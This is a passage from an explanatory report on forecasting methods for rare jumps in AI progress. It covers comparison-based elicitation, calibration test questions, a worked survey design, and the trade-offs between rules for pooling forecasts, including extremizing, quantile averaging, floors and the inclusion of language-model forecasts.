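A survey can also avoid asking for tiny numbers by asking whether a jump is more or less likely than an event with a known chance. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* offers indirect support for this approach. It describes a computer tool that asks people to choose repeatedly between values and calculates a range from their choices. In four experiments against eight methods of direct estimation, the tool gave more accurate best guesses and greatly reduced overconfidence. However, those experiments were about estimating quantities, and the public's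 extinction forecasts show that comparison events can also shift people's answers towards the probabilities of those events.

The examples should therefore cover the whole plausible range. Dice and coins are convenient because people can work out the odds:

| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| One six with one die | 16.7% |
| Two sixes with two dice | 2.8% |
| Seven heads in a row | 0.8% |
| Ten heads in a row | 0.1% |
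| Seventeen heads in a row | 0.0008% |

One untested way to ask about a jump in AI progress is to have forecasters compare its likelihood with dice rolls and coin flips. A forecaster who considers a jump less likely than rolling two sixes with two dice but more likely than flipping seven heads in a row has given a probability of about 1% to 3% without having to name a number.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that it would study such methods. Morris describes plans to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves about very small probabilities, to score them in simulated worlds where researchers know the true chances, and to try comparisons with events such as lightning strikes. The simulated worlds would be especially valuable because researchers wouldn't have to wait for rare events to happen. The institute does not appear to have published results by December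 2026, although LEAP has since reported that it is testing the effects of framing on its own panel.

### Questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's method for consulting experts includes a test. Besides the questions the researchers want answered, experts answer about ten whose answers the researchers already know or soon will. They typically give a low, middle and high value, with what they think is a 90% chance that the truth lies between the low and the high. The researchers then count how often it does. Cooke uses the results to decide how much weight to give each expert, but they are also a good check on whether people have understood the format.

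Ten questions are enough to detect serious overconfidence. If an expert's 90% ranges are well calibrated, there is only about a 0.2% chance that five or fewer of the ten will contain the answer. But ten questions are far too few to test probabilities as small as 1%. If an expert names values that they give a 1% chance of being exceeded, and the true chance is 5%, there is still a 60% chance that none of the ten outcomes will exceed them. Passing the test is therefore a reason to trust a forecaster's ordinary ranges, but only a weak reason to trust their probability of a jump.

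### A worked set of questions

A set of more specific questions can replace "Will takeoff be discontinuous?", which names no measure, trend or date.

Epoch AI's capabilities index is a reasonable measure because it combines many benchmarks and has no fixed maximum. METR's time horizon is less suitable for now because its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The organisers would use the best score of any publicly available model, since outsiders can't check models that companies haven't released. A jump in unreleased models would need a separate question and an evaluator with access to them.

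The organisers must publish the expected rate of progress before anyone answers, or a later argument about the trend could decide the result. Suppose they use 14 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models, though in practice they should update this with the latest scores. The choice matters a good deal because o1-mini was about 0.9 years ahead of the old trend of six points a year when it was released, but would be only about 0.2 years ahead of a trend of 14.

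For each new record set between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, the organisers would use AI Impacts' formula to calculate the lead over the trend. A model that beat the record by 35 points after three months would have a lead of 35 ÷ 14 − 0.25, or 2.25 years. A ten-year jump would require a gain of at least 140 points in one release, more than 20 times the gain from o1-mini. Nearly everyone would give that a near-zero probability, so the survey should also ask about leads of one, two and five years. In a comment on the XPT, Vasco Grilo made a similar point about extinction. The tournament asked about the deaths of 10% of humanity and about a fall to 5,000 survivors, but about nothing in between, and Grilo suspected that many forecasters who answered the second question were picturing something less extreme.

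Scores on the index are uncertain, so the organisers should also specify beforehand whether the central estimate counts or only the low end of the range. They should say which version applies if Epoch AI revises old scores or abandons the index.

The next table gives the questions themselves and the evidence for each.

| Part | Question | Evidence for the method |
|---|---|---|
| Range | What are the lowest and highest realistic values for the largest lead, what is your best guess, and how sure are you of the range? | Tested on experts in other fields |
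| Distribution | Which leads does the largest one have a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding? | Tested, and better at identifying good forecasters |
| Far tail | Which lead has only a 1% chance of being exceeded? | Proposed but untested |
| Thresholds | How likely is a lead of at least one, two, five and ten years? | Common practice, but sensitive to wording when the answer is near zero |
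| Speed | How many points will the best score gain in the fastest 12 months? (same percentages) | Inferred from the difference between speed and jumps |
| Condition | Suppose METR estimates by the end of 2027 that a leading company is progressing at three times its historical rate. How likely is a two-year lead? How likely is it without such an estimate? How likely is the estimate? | METR's pilot used similar questions, but nobody has shown that they improve accuracy for rare events |
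| Comparison | Is a two-year lead more or less likely than two sixes with two dice? | Tested for quantities, inferred for small probabilities |
| Known answers | How far ahead of trend was the largest advance in chess programs' ratings from 1984 to 2018? (plus about nine others) | Tested for ordinary ranges, too few questions for the tail |

The speed question separates forecasters who expect a steep climb from those who expect a jump. A forecaster might expect the index to gain 60 points in a year, more than four times the old rate, through a dozen releases of five points each. They would give a high answer on speed and a very low one on leads.

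Asking for the same belief in several ways also exposes contradictions. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that the largest lead will exceed 1.5 years and a 1% chance that it will exceed three. The chance of a two-year lead must then be between 1% and 5%. Asked directly, the forecaster says 10%. In answer to the conditional question, they give METR's estimate a 30% chance, and put a two-year lead at 20% with it and 2% without it. That implies

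30% × 20% + 70% × 2% = 7.4%

An ordinary survey would have recorded only one of these numbers, but here the organisers can show the forecaster all three and ask which to change. In several experiments, researchers improved accuracy considerably by adjusting sets of related answers until they were consistent, but those experiments did not use probabilities this small. It is also a guess that accuracy would improve if forecasters made the adjustments themselves, but they could then explain what they got wrong.

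The questioner should ask anyone who answers 0% whether they think the event is impossible or just less likely than some small figure, such as 0.1%. Many will probably have rounded down. Those who do mean impossible should explain what rules the event out, since a physical limit is a very different reason from a failure to imagine how it could happen.

The organisers could also measure how much their wording affects the answers. They would randomly assign each panel member to one of four versions of the threshold questions, using either percentages or odds, with or without the dice and coins. METR's 18 participants would be too few for this, but LEAP's 339 experts would make groups of about 85. If the groups' medians for a ten-year jump differed by a factor of ten, the organisers should publish all four medians, because readers couldn't tell from a single figure how much the wording had affected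 it.

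## How to combine forecasts without losing the tail

Most readers of a survey see only one number, such as the panel's median. For small probabilities, that number depends heavily on how the organisers combined the answers. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a ten-year jump in AI within the next decade at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 8% and 30%. The table shows four rules for pooling these forecasts, and what happens if the lowest forecast is exactly zero instead of 0.1%.

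| Pooling rule | Result if the lowest forecast is 0.1% | Result if the lowest forecast is 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 0% |
| Median | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 0.03% | 0% |

To find the geometric mean of odds, the organisers convert each probability to odds, multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back to a probability. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log odds. Extremizing pushes a pooled forecast further from 50%, here by doubling its log odds.

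The highest result is more than 200 times the lowest. A government that prepares at any probability above 2% would act on the mean but not on any of the other results. The choice of rule matters much less on ordinary questions. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that most of the methods it compared had very similar accuracy and calibration. If the five forecasters had said 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, all four rules in the table would have given 50%.

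### When each rule makes sense

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a blog post, points out that the mean is the right choice if one forecaster has a roughly correct model of AI progress and nobody knows which one. If each of the five forecasters is equally likely to be that person, there is a one-in-five chance that the right probability is 30%, which alone contributes six of the mean's 7.9 percentage points.

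The mean therefore depends mostly on the highest forecast, and that forecast may be wrong. A reader of the post described ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the mean is about one in 100, which is absurd. Another reader replied with a case in which the tenth person is right because they looked up a fact the others had only guessed. Nobody can distinguish the two cases using only the forecasts.

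Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded Epoch AI, recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default. Under this rule, the difference between 1% and 0.1% counts for about as much as the difference between 50% and 9%. If new evidence leads the lowest forecaster to cut their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the geometric mean falls from 1.8% to 0.7%, while the arithmetic mean stays at 7.9%. Sevilla argues that someone with good evidence for such a low estimate should be able to affect the result.

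But a very low number doesn't always come from good evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that one unreliable forecaster can move the average log odds without limit. If the lowest forecaster said one in a trillion, the geometric mean would drop to 0.03%, even if two of the other four said 8% and 30%. One person in a group of five can move the arithmetic mean by at most 20 percentage points.

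The geometric mean does have the advantage that, when forecasters agree on the strength of new evidence, it gives the same result whether they update before or after their forecasts are pooled. Suppose a laboratory reports a result that all five forecasters consider 20 times as likely if a jump is coming as if it isn't. The geometric mean gives about 26% in either order, while the mean gives 63% if the organisers pool first and 36% if the forecasters update first.

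Critics of the geometric mean see this consistency as a fault because the weights stay equal even when the evidence favors some forecasters over others. The forecaster who said 30% had expected such a result much more than the others, and so now deserves more trust. If one of the five models is correct, Bayes' rule raises that forecaster's weight from a fifth to just over half. With the new weights, the mean of the updated forecasts is also 63%.

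The geometric mean can also give forecasts for parts of a period that don't add up to the forecast for the whole, and the problem is severe in the tail. Suppose two forecasters both see a 10% chance that the first ten-year jump will come within a decade. One gives 9.9% to the first five years and 0.1% to the next five, and the other does the reverse. Pooling their forecasts for the whole decade gives 10%, but pooling each half separately gives about 1% per half, or 2% in total. Rescaling so that these and the chance of no jump add up to 100% raises the total only to 2.2%. An organiser could therefore reduce a 10% forecast to about 2% just by splitting the question in two.

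The median makes sense if forecasters are as likely to be too high as too low. It protects the result from a single careless answer, but it ignores how high the high answers are. If the top two forecasters in the example had both said 90%, the median would still be 1%. The median is also unstable when opinion is split. A sixth forecaster who said 8% would raise it from 1% to 4.5%, and one who said 0.5% would lower it to 0.75%.

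The geometric mean of several probabilities is zero if any one of them is zero. McAndrew and Reich's average of disease modellers' forecasts still gave some probability to a COVID-19 case count that most of the modellers had in effect ruled out. With the geometric mean, one modeller could have ruled out that count in the combined forecast by giving it zero probability.

### Evidence from ordinary questions

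In most of the available comparisons, the median or the geometric mean performs better than the mean. On about 850 resolved yes-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had an average Brier score of 0.130, the median 0.134 and the mean 0.138. These differences are small. The forecasts ranged only from 1% to 99%, so the comparison can't show how to treat the difference between 1% and 0.01% when combining forecasts.

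In the XPT, taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, so pooling forecasts mattered much more than choosing the right group. But many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and on such questions the combining rule that gives the lowest probability always scores best.

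This makes it hard to learn from experience which rule is better for rare events. In the five-forecaster example, the median of 1% has a better expected Brier score than the mean of 7.9% unless the true chance is above about 4.5%, halfway between them. If the true chance were 8%, the mean would be almost exactly right. But across 20 independent questions like this one, there would still be a 19% chance that none of the events happened, and the median would then look better.

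Pooling also can't correct an error that everyone makes. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improved geopolitical forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, meaning random errors that differ from person to person. If all five forecasters have overlooked the same route to a jump in AI progress, the average of their forecasts will omit it too.

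### Extremizing

A group can have good reason to be more confident than any of its members. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that forecasters who know they lack information sensibly stay closer to 50%. If they have different pieces of information and all lean the same way, a person who knew everything they know would be more confident. Their other reason is that random errors near either end of the scale pull the mean towards the middle, though not the median. They correct a pooled probability p with the formula

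pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which multiplies the log odds by a. If a is 1, nothing changes, and a larger a pushes the forecast further from 50%. They looked for the value of a that gave the best Brier score on 80 yes-no questions from the first year of their geopolitical forecasting study. For each question, they divided the forecasters into two groups by how expert they considered themselves.

| Forecasters and pooling rule | Best value of a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
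|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The less expert group needed more extremizing, as one would expect if knowing less had kept their forecasts closer to 50%. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) also found, in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, that extremizing the average log odds beat several common rules for combining forecasts. They tested this on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people.

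These are large improvements, but the same values of a would drastically lower the forecast for a rare event. An a of 1.78 turns the five forecasters' median from 1% into 0.03%, and an a of 3.08 turns their mean from 7.9% into 0.05%. The tournament results give little support for such cuts, because the Brier score hardly penalises cutting a correct 1% to 0.03%. Baron and colleagues chose the Brier score assuming that the probabilities at which people would act are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. For a jump in AI, many of the important thresholds for action are probably below 5%.

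Extremizing can look worse under the log score. On the Metaculus questions, extremizing the geometric mean by a factor of 2.5 left the Brier score almost unchanged, at 0.131, but raised the average log penalty from 0.409 to 0.430. A milder factor of 1.5 did better on recent questions. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla warns that choosing the factor gives researchers an extra degree of freedom. With hindsight, they can nearly always find a factor that would have improved past forecasts, but it may not suit the next set.

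Baron and colleagues also left out a question that seemed misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but when a rare event happens, the average forecast will usually have been on the wrong side, and extremizing makes that error larger.

**The starting point matters more than the multiplier.** Extremizing away from 50% assumes that forecasters with no information would say 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) instead describe extremizing as a move away from the marginal mean, which for a yes-no question is the base rate. *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows why this matters. Suppose two experts start from a base rate of 10%, and each finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 25%. Each piece of evidence triples the odds, so together they raise the odds ninefold, from 1:9 to 9:9, which is a probability of 50%.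 Extremizing away from 50% would instead lower the pooled forecast below 25%.

The same thing can happen with a jump in AI. If two forecasters start from AI Impacts' base rate of about 1.4% per decade and independent evidence leads each of them to 5%, their combined probability should be about 16%. Doubling the log odds of 5% would instead give 0.3%. For the five forecasters, doubling the log-odds distance from the base rate to their geometric mean gives 2.2%. With a base rate of 6%, which includes AI Impacts' doubtful cases, the same method gives 0.5%. Starting from 50% gives only 0.03%.

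**Forecasters who share the same information shouldn't become more confident because they agree.** If five people read the same METR report and each concludes that the chance is 1%, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and the pooled forecast should stay at 1%. Baron and colleagues say that a pooled forecast needs no correction when forecasters already have all the available information. They also expect that it should be pushed less toward 0% or 100% when nobody could obtain the missing information. Both conditions seem close to being met for AI jumps, because much of the evidence is public and nobody knows whether an undiscovered method will work. Employees of AI companies who have private results are an exception.

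Doubt about a shared argument also limits how low the pooled forecast should go. Suppose all five forecasters rely on the same argument that progress will stay smooth, and that the chance of a jump is 1.4% if the argument is wrong. Accepting the extremized forecast of 0.03% then requires being about 98% sure that the argument is sound. The forecasters' agreement can't justify that confidence, because they all started from it.

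### Pooling whole distributions

Many surveys ask forecasters for whole distributions, such as the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by each year. Organisers can average the probabilities forecasters give for each year, or they can average quantiles, such as everyone's median year and everyone's 5% year.

The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose two forecasters have normal distributions with a standard deviation of three years, one centred on 2034 and the other on 2050.

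| Date of full automation | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Average of probabilities | Average of quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2034 | 50% | almost 0% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 2039 to 2045 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 68% |
| After 2050 | almost 0% | 50% | 25% | 0.4% |

Averaging quantiles turns an even chance of automation before 2034 into a near-zero forecast. It also makes the most likely period one that both forecasters consider unlikely. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) show in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that the two methods always give the same average date, but that averaging quantiles gives a narrower distribution. When two forecasters have averages m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, averaging their probabilities gives a variance of

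(s₁² + s₂²)/2 + (m₁ − m₂)²/4

The second term comes from the forecasters' disagreement. In the example, it raises the pooled standard deviation from three years to 8.5. Averaging quantiles would leave it at three years even if the forecasters' dates were a century apart. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) shows that this is because the variance of a quantile average doesn't depend on the distance between the forecasts.

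The narrower distribution is sometimes better. When Lichtendahl and colleagues tested both methods on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, averaging quantiles did better than averaging probabilities. Cooke found the opposite across 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 questions with known answers. A statistical test rejected the quantile average as inaccurate in 28 of the studies and the average of probabilities in two.

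Wider tails aren't always better, even in forecasts of an epidemic. *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, by Yu, Taylor and Meng, compares ways of combining forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The 95% ranges were 706 deaths wide on average when probabilities were averaged, and 377 when quantiles were averaged. Averaging quantiles was about 12% more accurate for the country as a whole, but about 5% less accurate on average across the 52 places studied, which included the states. It did better in the upper tail overall, although the pattern varied from state to state.

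For dates of full automation, averaging probabilities still seems safer than averaging quantiles. Economists who forecast next year's inflation usually differ over details, and a compromise between them is plausible. But a forecaster who expects automation in 2034 and one who expects it in 2050 may hold incompatible views of how AI research works, and the truth could easily be close to one of them. Cooke compared a study in which averaging quantiles worked well with one in which it failed badly. In both, some of the experts' ranges did not overlap, and the main difference was where the correct answers fell, which nobody could have known beforehand.

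Taking medians is a third option. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that under certain conditions it makes no difference whether organisers take the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. The result is better calibrated than an average of probabilities if the experts are independent and well calibrated. But if three of five forecasters had the 2034 distribution and two had the 2050 one, the median would be the 2034 distribution. The later dates would lose nearly all their probability, although 40% of the panel favoured them.

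### Floors, weights and schools of thought

A floor replaces any forecast below a chosen minimum with that minimum. The geometric mean needs one because a single forecast of zero makes the whole mean zero. Recalibrating the forecasts afterwards doesn't fix this, because the formula that Han and Budescu use leaves a probability of zero unchanged. The level of the floor affects the result. If the lowest of the five forecasters says zero, a floor of 0.1% gives a geometric mean of 1.8%, a floor of 0.01% gives 1.1%, and a floor of one in a million gives 0.45%. Organisers should therefore choose the floor before they see the forecasts.

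A floor overcorrects when forecasters have good reasons for going lower. Suppose every forecaster has good reason to put the chance that world energy consumption doubles within a year at one in 100,000. A 1% floor would raise the pooled forecast a thousandfold. It is better to apply the floor only to forecasts of exactly zero, after asking the forecasters who gave them whether they had rounded down. A floor is hardly necessary when forecasts are combined by taking their mean.

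Organisers can also give more weight to people who do well on test questions. Cooke's performance weights had the best combined score for accuracy and informativeness in 40 of the 49 studies, though he calculated the weights from the same questions he used to score them. Only 140 of the 530 experts would have passed the statistical test on their own, which is a strong reason to look for the better ones. Yet an equal-weight average of everyone's probabilities failed in only two studies, probably because disagreement between the experts widened ranges that were too narrow.

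Weights based on tail questions are much less stable. In a test with 40 independent questions about unlikely events, one forecaster might always say 0.1% and another always say 8%. If the organisers weight each person by the probability they gave to the actual set of results, the first forecaster gets 27 times as much weight as the second when none of the events happens. When one happens, the second gets about three times as much as the first. If the true rate is 2%, there is a 45% chance that none happens, so luck largely determines which forecaster gets more weight.

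Such weights would overcorrect towards low forecasts after a calm period, as they might have if they were based on American house prices before 2006, and towards high forecasts if the organisers had picked their test questions from famous surprises. Limiting the weights, for example so that no forecaster counts more than twice as much as any other, would reduce both errors.

Another correction is to pool forecasts within each school of thought, then across schools. Suppose the three lowest of the five forecasters think that computing power will limit AI research, and the two highest think that automated research will accelerate itself. People in the same school share a model and differ mostly in details, so the geometric mean is reasonable within each group. It gives 0.4% for the first school and 16% for the second. The schools have rival models, so the arithmetic mean works better across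 them. If the organisers consider both schools equally likely to be right, the pooled forecast is 8.3%.

With this method, a school doesn't gain influence just because the organisers recruited more of its members. The ratio of superforecasters to experts in METR's pilot, for example, isn't evidence about the future of AI. But the method can give a fringe view as much weight as a well-supported one. If the organisers treat the forecaster who said 30% as a school of one and group the other four together, the pooled forecast rises from 8.3% to 15%. They should therefore define the schools by asking forecasters for their reasons before looking at their numbers, and state how much weight each school gets and why.

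When the schools disagree about one condition, such as whether AI will fully automate AI research, organisers can pool the forecasts of that condition on their own. They can then pool the forecasts of a jump with full automation, and those of a jump without it. Someone who later changes their mind about automation can recalculate the overall probability of a jump.

Whatever rule they use, organisers should publish the spread of answers beside the pooled number. Two of the five forecasters were above the 2% at which the government in the earlier example should prepare, and three were below it. A reader who sees only the median of 1% or the mean of 7.9% can't know this. For the extreme societal events in METR's pilot, the midpoint between the superforecasters' 0.5% and the experts' 18% is about 9%, which describes neither group's view.

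Publishing the spread can mislead too, if readers pay most attention to the highest or lowest answer. If each of the 339 experts on LEAP's panel has a 1% chance of misplacing a decimal point, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will. The range from lowest to highest also tends to widen as a panel grows, even if opinion stays the same. It is more informative to publish the quartiles and the share of answers below 0.1%, between 0.1% and 1%, and so on.

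### Pools that include language models

Language models are now accurate enough that organisers may want to include them in a combined forecast. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The top system, from Cassi AI, combines several models. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation. The questions also resolve fairly soon, and the result gives little evidence about probabilities near zero.

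Running one model many times is easy, so its forecasts can quickly outnumber the others in a pool. If the organisers added ten runs of one model to the five forecasts, all at 0.5%, the mean would fall from 7.9% to 3% and the median from 1% to 0.5%. But the runs share the same training and many of the same errors, so they should count as one forecaster, which would make the mean 6.7%. Models from different companies may also share much of their training data, so organisers have little reason to extremize when those models agree. For forecasts of growing quantities, organisers should also check the models' upper tails separately, since more capable models sometimes made larger errors there when a trend broke.
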